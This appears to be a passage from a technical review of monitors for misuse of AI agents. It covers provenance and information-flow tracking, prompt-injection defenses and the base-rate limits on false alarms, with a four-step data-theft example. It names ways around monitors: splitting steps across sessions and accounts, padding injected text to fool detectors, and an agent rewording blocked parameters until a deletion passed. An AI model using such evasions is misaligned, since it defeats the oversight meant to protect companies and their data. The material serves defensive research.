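| Scan the network | A connection to the company's network | The user knows that db-7 exists and holds a database |
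| Test passwords on db-7 | db-7's address | A working login for db-7 |
| Export the customer table | db-7's address and a working login | A file of customer records |
| Upload the file | The file and the address of an outside server | The records are outside the company |

The resulting graph runs scan → password test → export → upload. Another arrow goes directly from the scan to the export, because the export also needs db-7's address.

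These arrows mark only what could have made a step possible. An agent's log often also shows where a step's inputs actually came from, and *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that uses this information to restrict what agents do. Its graph has a node for the user's prompt and one for each tool call. When one call's output supplies an argument of a later call, an arrow labeled with the argument's name joins them. In the theft, the server's address comes from the scan, the login from the password test, the file from the export, and the outside server's address from the prompt.

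Suppose the user runs the scan on Monday and pastes the map into a new session on Thursday. In an Agent-Sentry graph of Thursday's session, the server's address comes from the prompt, so the graph doesn't trace it back to the scan. The monitor can still draw the prerequisite arrow from the scan if it has kept a record of Monday's session. But the same rule would link Monday's scan to a password test by a colleague who has known about db-7 for years.

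If an authorised security tester makes the same four requests as the thief, the graph has the same nodes and arrows. It shows the order of events and that each step gave the user the means to take the next, but it doesn't record whether the company had agreed to the activity.

### Adding permission to the graph

*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) introduces AuthGraph, a defense against prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. AuthGraph compares a graph of what the agent did with a graph of what it should do. In one example, an agent with a booking task tries to fetch a page from an attacker's site, and AuthGraph blocks the call because it is unrelated to the booking. This works because the user is honest, so the request is a reliable guide to what the agent should do. The request is not a reliable guide when the user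 is malicious, because the harmful action is then part of the request.

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) takes permission from outside the conversation. An operator, such as an employer, lists the allowed tools and actions. Users can obtain further approvals only through the approval function of the program that runs the agent, so a sentence in a document claiming that someone has approved a payment does not authorize it. Each approval covers one exact set of parameters and, by default, expires after 30 minutes or three uses.

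This design covers a malicious user only when someone else is the operator. For example, it could stop an employee from misusing a company's agent. But someone who attacks a stranger's network from a personal account is both user and operator, and would write the rules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their separation of the two roles does not apply here.

### Network evidence and its counterparts

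A network sensor corresponds to a classifier that scores an agent's run one step at a time. As with a sensor, what it can observe depends on its position. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that reads only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, collected at a gateway, because prompts and reasoning may be confidential. Such a detector can be used in more places but has no access to the user's stated purpose. Even a complete record of tool calls can miss their later effects. In one deployment, Zhang and colleagues found an effect about 25 seconds after a tool had finished, with no corresponding event in their records. The older kind of log, taken from the machine on which the agent works, would therefore still be useful for monitoring.

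In agent logs, an account plays the role that an IP address plays in network alerts. Both stand in for a person, and an attacker can replace either. Valdes and Skinner's system treated two addresses in the same subnet as a partial match, but account names have no equivalent of a subnet. A service would have to group accounts using other evidence, such as payment details or shared targets. One account may also send requests for a whole company, much as a whole office can share one IP address.

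A session loosely resembles a process. When one process starts another, the operating system records it, and HOLMES uses these records to treat the child of a suspicious process as suspicious too. An agent that hands work to a sub-agent can leave a similar record. But when a user opens two sessions on different days, their only common parent is the user, whose notes and memory are not in any log.

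The flow of data through files has the closest match in agent logs. *Provenance-based Intrusion Detection* (Han, Pasquier and Seltzer, 2018) gives the example of an insider whose script gathers documents on a server and then sends them to another machine. A provenance graph shows these steps as one connected chain. The equivalent in an agent's log is one tool's output reappearing as another tool's input, such as the exported table in the upload.

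Attack stages carry over well when the misuse is a network intrusion. Security analysts can use ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques grouped by purpose. The four steps of the theft fit its categories of discovery, credential access, collection and exfiltration. *CyberClear* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that reconstruct attacks from logs. One of the agents checks the reconstruction partly against ATT&CK.

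There is much less to build on for other kinds of misuse. Isak and Dressman's checklists for a phishing kit and a Molotov cocktail give components but not an order of events. Zhang and colleagues sort attacks on agents into nine overlapping categories of effect, including credential exposure, destructive changes and spread to other machines. They present these as a way of describing their own collection and do not claim it is complete. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a monitor that compares an agent's path with a library of known attack paths, which is useful only for attacks in the library. A monitor for staged fraud would probably need a new catalogue.

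Anomaly detectors can be trained without examples of attacks. *Skynet* (2026) describes one that trains only on benign runs. It turns the activity of several cooperating agents into a graph and compares it with graphs of those runs. This approach seems most promising for an agent that does routine work for one company. A general-purpose service has no comparable routine, and unusual requests there are often harmless.

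### What a language model can read

Agent logs record what the work is for, which packets mostly don't. If an agent had made the intruder's telnet login that Cui's program failed to link, its log would contain the request that led to the login, perhaps a plan, and the commands that followed. A language model can read these records and check whether they fit together. If a user asks for an inventory, for example, a network scan makes sense but a password test needs explaining.

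Users can lie about their purpose, as the attackers in Anthropic's 2025 case did, but a monitor can still compare the purposes they give for different tasks. For example, a user might describe a scan of a server as an inventory, a password test on it as an audit, and an export from it as a sales report. Each explanation might be true, but giving all three for the same server is a weak signal that a record of addresses and ports would not contain.

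The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that an agent's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable source. This is because recent models can solve harder problems without writing their reasoning down and are better at leaving things out of it when told to.

### One context, many inputs

A provenance graph of a computer is informative because most programs never touch most files. Inside an agent, nearly everything passes through one model. The prompt, the scan results and the exported records all sit in the same context, which the model reads in full before producing each new call, so every output may depend on every earlier input.

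If a monitor draws an arrow for each possible dependence between tool calls, a run of n calls has n(n − 1)/2 arrows. The four-step theft would have a tolerable six arrows instead of four, but a run of 200 calls would have 19,900, whether it was an attack or a software update. The path factor that HOLMES uses to discard weak links does not help when every path runs through the same model.

Information-flow control has the same difficulty. It attaches labels to data, carries them along as a program uses the data, and checks them before any sensitive action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

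The assumption that everything depends on everything is also often wrong. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (2026) examined 353 pairs, each with an input to a language model and a dangerous operation in the surrounding program. Reviewers judged that the input could reach the operation in 110 of them, so a rule that always predicted a connection would have been right 31% of the time. These pairs come from application code, so the share may differ for long agent runs.

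Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured what the lost precision costs. In their basic scheme, the label of the context combines the labels of all the messages in it:

ℓ(context) = ℓ(m₁) ⊔ ℓ(m₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(mₙ)

The symbol ⊔ means that the stricter label applies, so one untrusted email makes the whole context untrusted. For confidential data, a label can be the set of people allowed to read it, and combining two labels leaves only the people who appear in both. Suppose the customer table's label lists only the company's staff. Once the agent has read the table, this scheme correctly blocks the upload to an outside server, but it also blocks an email to a supplier about printer paper, because the same context produced it.

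### Restoring precision with flow labels

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, a system that keeps sensitive or untrusted data out of the model's context. When a tool returns such data, FIDES stores them in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still pass the variable to another tool, and the data keep their label. In the example, FIDES would still block the upload of the customer table but could let the email about printer paper go out.

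Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what the data contain, as when a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar entry. FIDES can send the emails to a second, isolated model that has no tools and may reply only "true" or "false". The main model then receives one bit, which leaves almost no room for hidden instructions. If the answer is "true", the isolated model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

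The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. The table shows the percentage of tasks that an agent using GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Setting | No label checks | Checks with one label for the whole context | Checks with FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
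| Slack messages | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

No prompt injections succeeded with either kind of check, compared with 152 against the unprotected agent. FIDES recovered part of the lost work in three settings but did worse in travel, because many travel tools could run in an untrusted context anyway and GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%. These figures measure blocked work, but in a monitor that flags actions instead of blocking them, the same imprecision would presumably cause false alarms.

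FIDES tracks data that move from one place to another but not data that merely influence a decision. For example, if the scan shows that db-7 runs old software, the agent may choose a particular attack for that reason without including any text from the scan in its next call. Costa and colleagues considered blocking this kind of influence too restrictive. *SPA* (2026) is stricter. It requires the agent to write a plan first, and every step inside an "if" or a loop inherits the label of the data that decided whether the step would run.

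Cai, Wen and Tang (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, look for both kinds of dependence after the fact. Their system, NeuroTaint, builds a provenance graph from an agent's log and saves it between sessions, so a note stored on one day can still be traced to its origin when the agent retrieves it three days later. When the agent makes a sensitive call, NeuroTaint compares the call's arguments with the sources that might have reached it. It looks first for an exact marker it planted in the source, then for shared text, and then for similar meaning. If it finds none of these, it asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call if the source had contained something neutral.

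Cai and colleagues tested this on 400 scenarios, in half of which information really passed from an untrusted source to a sensitive call.

| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 92.1% | 50.5% |
| Recall | 93.5% | 54.0% |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| Missed flows, out of 200 | 13 | 92 |

This result is the best evidence that a monitor can recover much of the precision lost in the shared context. But the same researchers built the benchmark around the flows NeuroTaint was designed to find, while FIDES was designed to block actions, not to reconstruct what had happened. On two older benchmarks, which tested recognition of unsafe actions, the systems performed almost identically. Ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses involved repeated paraphrasing, delayed reuse from memory or similarly faint traces of the source. Most of its false alarms came from calls that shared the source's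 topic or used facts the model could have supplied without the source.

When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flows that NeuroTaint had flagged, precision rose to 100% and recall fell to 89.5%. Alert correlation divides the work in a similar way, with a program assembling the evidence and an analyst judging it.

Cruder matching works less well. AGATE compares fragments of text that the agent has read with the text it is about to send or write. In a test of 11 harmless file-processing tasks, six had at least one denial. Five of the eight denials came from legitimate reuse of a file's content, which produces the same pattern as a leak. The matching also missed a permanent deletion of emails. AGATE blocked a step in that task, but the agent then rewrote the parameters and the deletion request went through.

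Speed is a smaller obstacle, at least within one session. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a system that takes under a millisecond to search a session's provenance graph before each tool call. Skynet's scoring took about 5 milliseconds at the first step of a run and 30 at the tenth. NeuroTaint, which works after the run ends, added a quarter of a second per run on average.

Most of this work was designed to stop prompt injection, which limits its use against staged misuse. FIDES treats the user's messages as trusted by default, so a thief's requests start with the most trusted label. If the company ran the agent and had labelled its data, FIDES's confidentiality labels would still block the upload of the customer table, whoever asked for it. They would also block the authorised tester until the company granted an exception. If an outsider points an agent at the company's network, the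 data it finds there has no labels. A monitor could still use flow tracking to connect the steps, but it would need some other basis for flagging them as harmful.

### Links that no log records

Every flow-tracking method needs a record of the flow. NeuroTaint can follow a note from one session to another because the agent stores and retrieves it. If the user copies a map from Monday's session into a text editor and then pastes it into Thursday's session, the service records the map leaving and some text arriving, but has no record linking the two.

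A monitor can try to guess the missing link, much as Ning and colleagues guessed the attacks that their sensors had missed. If Thursday's request contains the same list of machines as Monday's output, in the same order, the user probably copied it. This check requires the service to keep Monday's output. AGATE stores a limited number of text fragments and discards the oldest first, so the relevant fragment may be gone if the user sends many requests or waits long enough before the next step. Rewording the list may also prevent a match, and two administrators at one company may innocently produce matching lists.

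An attacker may never paste any results back into the service. They can use one account to ask how to map a network and another to ask how to test passwords, then carry out both steps outside the service with ordinary tools. The service then has two answers and no tool calls to connect them. Researchers have proved a limit on what a service can detect in this situation.

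## Theory: false alarms when misuse is rare

Even a monitor that could see and link every step might raise mostly false alarms, because misuse is rare. Stefan Axelsson, then at Chalmers University of Technology, analyzed this problem for intrusion detection in 1999. His argument relies only on a rule of probability and assumptions about how often attacks happen, so it applies equally to monitors for AI agents.

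### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users. Its computers write about 1,000,000 audit records (log entries of actions) a day. Axelsson assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. The base rate, meaning the share of records affected by an attempted intrusion, is 20 in 1,000,000, or 2 in 100,000.

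Write I for an intrusion and A for an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the precision, which is the probability that an alarm is real:

P(I | A) = P(I)·P(A | I) / [P(I)·P(A | I) + P(not I)·P(A | not I)]

Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and raises a false alarm on only 1 in 100,000 harmless records. Then

P(I | A) = 0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.67

so a third of the alarms are still false. With a more realistic recall of 70%, precision falls only a little further, to 58%. The false positive rate matters far more. Axelsson treats every ten records as one event, which makes 100,000 events a day. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 events means one false alarm a day, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 means 100 of them, alongside at most two real ones. Precision is then about 2%.

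A detector that never raised an alarm would be right about 99.998% of the records, so overall accuracy is a useless measure here.

In a longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson compared these requirements with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, so between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would be real. A few came close to the required rate, but on test data that might not resemble ordinary traffic. Axelsson assumed that a security officer would tolerate at most half of all alarms being false, and thought even this limit generous. The evidence for it came from power stations, paper mills and similar plants, because nobody had yet run such experiments on security staff.

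The figure of two intrusions a day is a guess, and the false positive rate also depends on the unit of counting. Axelsson admits to having "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten records. Suppose the site has 24 users, each user's whole day counts as one case, and the two intruders use different accounts. The base rate is then 2 in 24, or 8%, and one false alarm a day is a false positive rate of 1 in 22, or 4.5%, instead of 1 in 100,000. The officer still sees two real alarms and one false one. A monitor that judges whole accounts can therefore tolerate a much higher false positive rate than one that judges single steps, and the two rates are not comparable.

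### The same calculation for agent sessions

Suppose a service runs a million agent sessions a day and 20 of them are misuse, the same base rate as in Axelsson's example. Its monitor has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 16 of the misuse sessions and about 10,000 benign ones, so about one alert in 626 is actual misuse. At five minutes per alert, reviewing a day's alerts would take more than 100 people working full time.

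To produce as many true alerts as false ones at the same recall, the monitor could flag only 16 benign sessions a day. That is a false positive rate of 1.6 in 100,000, or 625 times lower than 1%.

The number of misuse sessions is an assumption, and precision depends heavily on it. Recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 1% throughout the table.

| Misuse sessions per million | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
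|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 10,000 | 0.16% |
| 200 | 160 | 9,998 | 1.6% |
| 2,000 | 1,600 | 9,980 | 14% |
| 20,000 | 16,000 | 9,800 | 62% |

A monitor that is nearly useless when applied to all traffic could therefore be quite useful when applied to a small group of accounts that are already suspicious because of other evidence.

This problem doesn't show up in most tests of agent monitors because they contain so much misuse. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) reviews eleven evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' activity. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal cases, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the total. The paper also calculates how several detectors would perform if only 2% of sessions contained a successful prompt injection. One detector gave a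 random attacked run a higher score than a random harmless one 88% of the time. But at a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one, a precision of 7.6%. If 0.1% of sessions contained an attack, precision would be 0.4%.

The kind of benign activity mattered about as much as the amount. At the 2% attack rate, the same detector's precision was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all were look-alikes. These detectors are meant to catch hijacked agents rather than malicious users, but the same effect would presumably occur at a service with many security professionals among its customers.

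### What accumulating signals can achieve

The main attraction of linking weak signals is that several together can overcome a low base rate. The calculation is simplest with odds. The example above has 20 misuse sessions and 999,980 benign ones, so the odds of misuse are about 1 to 50,000. A signal that is four times as common in misuse sessions as in benign sessions multiplies these odds by four. A second signal of the same strength multiplies them by four again if the two signals are independent within each group. This means that benign sessions with the first signal are no more likely than other benign sessions to show the second, and the same is true among misuse sessions.

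Seven such signals bring the odds of misuse to about 1 to 3. Eight signals multiply the original odds by 4⁸, or 65,536, which brings them to 1.3 to 1. Misuse is then more likely than not, even though each signal is far too weak to act on alone.

A monitor can add logarithms instead of multiplying:

log odds after = log odds before + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | misuse) / P(xᵢ | benign)]

Here xᵢ records whether signal i appeared, and each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio. With logarithms to base 2, the starting value is about −15.6 and each signal adds 2. The total passes zero, the point of even odds, at the eighth signal. The monitor can keep a running total as the session proceeds. Valdes and Skinner's early network detector, described in *Adaptive, Model-based Monitoring*, similarly updated its estimate at intervals during a session.

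The absence of a signal is also evidence. Suppose each signal occurs in 40% of misuse sessions and 10% of benign ones. It is then missing from 60% of misuse sessions and 90% of benign ones, so its absence is weak evidence against misuse, and the monitor should subtract about 0.6. If the monitor checks for 20 signals and finds eight, it adds 16 for those eight and subtracts 7 for the other twelve. The odds of misuse are then only about 1 to 100. The monitor would have to find 11 of the 20 signals for misuse to be more likely than not.

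The next table shows how many alerts such a monitor would raise per day on average, if all 20 signals were independent.

| Flag a session with at least | Misuse sessions flagged, out of 20 | Benign sessions flagged, out of 999,980 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 signals | 11.7 | 416 | 3% |
| 9 signals | 8.1 | 60 | 12% |
| 10 signals | 4.9 | 7.2 | 41% |
| 11 signals | 2.6 | 0.7 | 78% |

This is far better than 10,000 false alerts a day. But a misuse session shows only eight of the signals on average, so a threshold that excludes nearly all benign sessions also misses most misuse.

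If the monitor could not have observed a signal, for instance because the service stores nothing for that customer, it should add zero rather than treat the signal as absent.

A short attack may not produce enough evidence either. If each step of the four-step theft gives one signal of this strength, the odds of misuse reach only 1 to 195 after the upload, even if the monitor ignores missing signals. For the odds to be even after four steps, each signal would have to be about 15 times as common in misuse as in ordinary use. Even odds after three steps, before the data leave the company, would require each signal to be about 37 times as common.

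Attackers can also add evidence that makes a run look harmless. Some of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues tested had learned to treat long tool outputs as a sign of a harmless run. When they added 1,200 characters to the attacker's planted text, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They measured only the effect on the detectors' scores, not whether the longer injections would still have fooled an agent.

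### When one job produces all the signals

The eight-signal result depends on the signals being independent, which they are not in security work. An authorised tester who maps a network will probably also test passwords, read configuration files and look for administrator accounts. The same harmless job produces all of these signals, so after the first, the others add little evidence of misuse.

If eight signals each appeared independently in 10% of benign sessions, all eight would appear together in one benign session in 100 million. At a million sessions a day, this would happen about once every 100 days. Suppose instead that 100 sessions a day are authorised tests that show all eight signals. Even if all 20 misuse sessions show them too, only 20 of the 120 alerts that require all eight signals will be correct, or 17%. Adding a ninth signal would improve this only if its frequency differed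 between the tests and the misuse.

A detector that combines weak signals can avoid counting the same evidence twice. Kruegel, Mutz and colleagues tried this in *Bayesian Event Classification for Intrusion Detection*, using a detector that looked for unusual inputs to system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The detector scored features such as an input's length, mix of characters and structure. Adding up the scores treats them as independent, but an odd mix of characters often comes with an odd structure. The character test is also unreliable on short inputs. The researchers built both facts into a Bayesian network, a model that represents which variables depend on which. They also gave less weight to features that had varied a lot in the training data.

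On a standard set of recorded attacks, the network raised half as many false alarms as the simple sum when both caught every attack. All the false alarms it avoided came from short inputs. Halving the false alerts in the agent example would still leave 5,000 a day. Experts also had to specify the dependencies and probabilities by hand, which would be harder for the varied work that people give to agents.

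Asking several language models to judge the same session doesn't remove the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much independent evidence a panel of such judges provides with the formula

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, 51 in total, where independence would predict fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten judges worth only 3.51 independent ones. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

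The formula gives only a rough idea of the loss, because it describes votes rather than signals and these judges were not monitoring agents for misuse. With the same correlation of 0.391, eight signals would be worth about two independent ones and would multiply the odds by about 19 instead of 65,536.

### Chains that arise by chance

Linking alerts also creates false alarms of its own. Suppose a service has 1,000 unrelated alerts and looks for any three that fit a template, such as a scan, a password test and an export. The number of possible triples is

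1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000

If one in a million random triples fits the template, a monitor with 1,000 alerts will find about 166 false chains. With 2,000 alerts, it will find about 1,330, eight times as many. Adding a fourth step to the template reduces the number of false chains only if fewer than about 1 in 1,000 unrelated alerts would fit that step, because each false triple has 997 other alerts that might complete it.

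Leskovec, Rajaraman and Ullman call the general warning "Bonferroni's principle" in their textbook *Mining of Massive Datasets*. Before searching, the analyst should calculate how many matches would occur if the data were random. If this number is much larger than the number of real cases, nearly every match will be false.

The book's opening chapter, *Data Mining*, gives an example in which the police search for pairs of conspirators who meet at hotels. There are a billion people, each of whom visits one of 100,000 hotels on one day in 100. Over 1,000 days, about 250,000 pairs will be at the same hotel on two different days by chance. If there are ten pairs of conspirators, the police have little hope of finding them. By the same arithmetic, requiring three shared days would leave less than one chance pair on average, but it would miss conspirators who met only twice. It would also still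 flag colleagues who always travel together, because their visits are not independent.

An experiment with network alerts shows the same effect. In *Real-Time Alert Correlation with Type Graphs*, Tedesco and Aickelin (2010) mixed fewer than 900 alerts from a staged attack with random alerts to make a million in total. Their program, which used Peng Ning's prerequisite model, drew between 148,000 and 888,000 links, depending on the settings and the size of the simulated network. After the program merged repeated alerts, the graph of the staged attack had only 58 nodes.

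A million alerts form about 500 billion pairs. Even in the worst case, the program linked only about one pair in 560,000, but with so many pairs, that still produced many chance links. They were most common on the smaller network, which had 256 addresses instead of 65,536, because unrelated alerts there more often shared an address. On the larger network, letting the program guess missing steps roughly doubled the number of links. The test was artificial because its alerts were random, and Tedesco and Aickelin note that a million alerts would normally accumulate over days or weeks. But real alerts might produce more coincidences, since many users of a network do similar work on the same few servers.

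### Reducing false alarms and what it costs

Low precision can be acceptable if false alarms impose little burden. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2005) discuss expected cost as an alternative to Axelsson's measure in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*. In the agent example, there are 625 false alerts for each true one, so acting on every alert is worthwhile only if the benefit of catching one misuse session outweighs the burden of 625 false alarms. That may be so when a false alarm takes five minutes of a reviewer's time and the misuse is a major theft. It is much less likely when each false alarm locks a customer out.

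This is a good reason to rank sessions for human review instead of blocking them. As Pramod and colleagues point out, the threshold then depends on how many cases reviewers can handle. A team that can review 200 of the million daily sessions needs a false positive rate of about 0.02%. Pramod and colleagues also mention a research set-up in which reviewers can examine 2% of runs, which here would mean 20,000 sessions a day. With human review, a theft may be complete before anyone opens the case, and reviewers have to read customers' private work. Misuse that ranks too low will go unread.

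Requiring a causal link between steps is the most direct way to reduce chance chains. If data passed from each step to the next in 1 in 1,000 false triples, a monitor facing 166 of them would find a false chain in about one batch of alerts out of six. However, the monitor would miss a user who copies results between sessions by hand, and it still could not distinguish testers from thieves.

A monitor can also learn what is normal for each customer, which changes the probabilities in the log-likelihood sum. Suppose 40% of misuse sessions include a network scan. A scan is then no evidence of misuse at a security firm where 40% of ordinary sessions also include one, but it multiplies the odds of misuse by 400 at an accounting firm where only 1 ordinary session in 1,000 does. Learning these rates could remove many false alarms, but new customers have no history to learn from, and someone who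 steals the security firm's account can scan without attracting attention. Axelsson warns that an attacker can also teach such a system that illegitimate activity is ordinary, for example by running harmless scans for several weeks.

A monitor that has learned one customer's habits might also produce more false alarms when that customer adopts new software. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced all the tool names with ones a detector had not seen in training, its false positive rate rose from 19% to 66%.

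Verifying authorisation helps when a single harmless job produces every signal. In the earlier example, 20 misuse sessions and 100 authorised tests showed all eight signals. If the service had approved 90 of the tests in advance and the monitor ignored them, precision would rise from 17% to 67%. The service would have to investigate applicants and keep its approvals up to date, and testers without approval would still face interruptions. Attackers would also have more reason to steal an approved account, since the monitor would ignore what they did with it.

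Finally, an operator can wait for more evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from Axelsson's problem and derives the optimal time to wait after a signal. The optimal rule is often hard to apply, so the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" rule that looks only a short way ahead. In simulations, the myopic rule behaved much like the optimal one and outperformed several common rules, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a set number of signals.

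Acting at every stage of an attack can be wasteful even without false alarms. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) analyses a simple system with three states and three possible responses. Even with perfect detectors, occasionally resetting the system is sometimes better in the long run than responding at the intermediate stages of an intrusion. Which policy is better depends on how attacks develop and how well the responses work.

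But waiting gives the attacker time, and an agent may finish the four-step theft in minutes. A service could allow the scan and the password test while it collects evidence, then hold the upload, which nobody can undo, until someone checks it. Honest users would then have to wait for their uploads. The approach also works only if the monitor still has a record of the earlier signals when the later ones arrive.

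## Theory: attacks spread thinly over time

A monitor can combine weak signals only while it keeps them, and most correlation systems discard old alerts. One reason is that memory eventually fills up, as it does in HOLMES. Retention rules are another limit, because if a provider deletes its records after 30 days, its monitor cannot compare two steps taken six weeks apart.

A longer memory also produces more chance links. Suppose a service has 100 unrelated alerts a day and, as in the earlier example, one in a million random triples fits a template. Extending the memory from a week to 30 days makes it about four times as long but raises the number of false chains from about 57 to about 4,500.

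Tedesco and Aickelin describe an earlier correlator that linked only alerts within a sliding time window, to limit memory use and computation. They object that this misses "low and slow" attacks. Their own program has no window and instead skips any alert that could only lead to the same links as an earlier one, so its memory use depends on how varied the alerts are rather than on how many arrive. Skipping these alerts does not remove chance links between alerts that differ.

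### Windows, decaying scores and permanent counters

A fixed window counts only recent signals, such as those from the last seven days. A decaying score gains a point with each signal and shrinks over time. A permanent counter also gains a point with each signal but never shrinks.

Suppose all three flag an account at 3 points, the window covers seven days, and the decaying score halves every seven days. The table shows the results when signals arrive at regular intervals.

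| | One signal a day | One signal a week | One signal every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window | Flags at the third signal | Never flags | Never flags |
| Decaying score | Flags at the fourth signal | Never flags | Never flags |
| Permanent counter | Flags at the third signal | Flags after two weeks | Flags after 60 days |

With one signal a week, the decaying score peaks at 1, then 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875. The peaks approach 2, so the score never reaches the threshold of 3. In general, if a fraction r of the score survives from one signal to the next, the score cannot exceed 1/(1 − r). Real signals arrive irregularly, so a cluster of them might still push the score over the threshold.

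The permanent counter catches the weekly signals, but if one signal every 30 days is normal, it will also flag every ordinary account within about two months. To be useful, a monitor with a long memory has to compare the number of signals it has recorded with the number that ordinary use would have produced in the same period.

### Testing two hypotheses as evidence arrives

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a method for this in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied it to port scans, in which someone tries many addresses on a network to find machines that accept connections. Scanners don't know which machines exist, so most of their attempts fail, while ordinary visitors usually succeed.

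The test compares the hypothesis that an outside address belongs to a scanner with the hypothesis that it is benign. Jung and colleagues assumed that 80% of a benign visitor's first connections to each machine succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's. The program keeps a likelihood ratio for each outside address, starting at 1. A scanner's first connection to a machine is four times as likely to fail as a benign visitor's (80% against 20%), so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4. Each success divides it by 4.

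The operator chooses the acceptable false positive rate α and the desired recall β. These determine two thresholds:

- If the ratio reaches β/α, the program flags a scanner.
- If the ratio falls to (1 − β)/(1 − α), the program accepts that the address is benign.
- Between the thresholds, the program waits for another connection.

With α = 1% and β = 99%, the thresholds are 99 and 1/99. Suppose an address fails twice, succeeds once, and then fails three more times. Its ratio goes 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the program flags it at the sixth connection. Any sequence that ends at the upper threshold is at least 99 times as likely from a scanner as from a benign visitor, so the false positive rate stays close to 1%, provided the assumed probabilities are right and the outcomes are independent.

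The test counts connections and ignores the time between them, so a pause doesn't lower the ratio. Jung and colleagues compared it with two existing detectors, Snort and Bro, on 24-hour logs from two research laboratories, Lawrence Berkeley and the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI). Snort flagged any address that contacted five machines within 60 seconds. Bro flagged an address after it tried 20 machines, but for common services Bro counted only failed connections.

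| | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, Berkeley | 96.0% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Precision, Berkeley | 96.3% | 100% | 61.5% |
| Machines contacted before the flag, Berkeley | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |
| Recall, ICSI | 99.2% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Precision, ICSI | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Machines contacted before the flag, ICSI | 4.1 | 36.9 | 6.0 |

The recall figures overstate how well the sequential test performs, because the suspect addresses were labelled using the same property that the test looks for. Nobody knew for certain which addresses belonged to scanners, so the researchers labelled an address as suspect if most of the machines it tried did not respond. They call their own argument "nearly circular". Better evidence is that the test flagged every scanner that Bro flagged, and did so after far fewer connections.

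Some slow activity still escaped detection, because 11 of the 83 machines infected with known worms had contacted so few addresses that the test was undecided when the log ended. A longer log might have settled these cases. Also, once the program accepts an address as benign, it ignores everything that address does later. That would be a serious flaw in a monitor of AI agents, because attackers can steal an honest customer's account.

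### Detecting a change with CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, handles behaviour that changes at an unknown time. It keeps a score S, which begins at zero, and updates it with each observation:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ_t)

Here ℓ_t is the log-likelihood ratio of the new observation, which is positive if the observation is more typical of misuse and negative if it is more typical of ordinary use. The monitor raises an alarm when the score S reaches a threshold h. Because the score cannot fall below zero, a thief can't use years of earlier harmless activity to offset new evidence of misuse.

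The threshold determines how the operator trades false alarms against delay. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines the average run length as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. This grows exponentially with the threshold, as *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains, provided the score tends to drift downwards in ordinary use. The delay in detecting a real change grows only in proportion to the threshold. According to *High-Dimensional Sequential Change Detection* (2025), it also shrinks as the changed behaviour becomes easier to tell from normal behaviour. Approximately:

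average run length ≥ e^h  and  delay ≈ h / D

where D is the average value of ℓ after the change.

Suppose a monitor checks each account once a day for a weak signal that appears on 10% of ordinary days and 20% of days during a slow attack. A day with the signal adds ln(0.20/0.10), or 0.69, to the account's score, and a day without it adds ln(0.80/0.90), or −0.12. During an attack, the score rises by an average of 0.044 a day.

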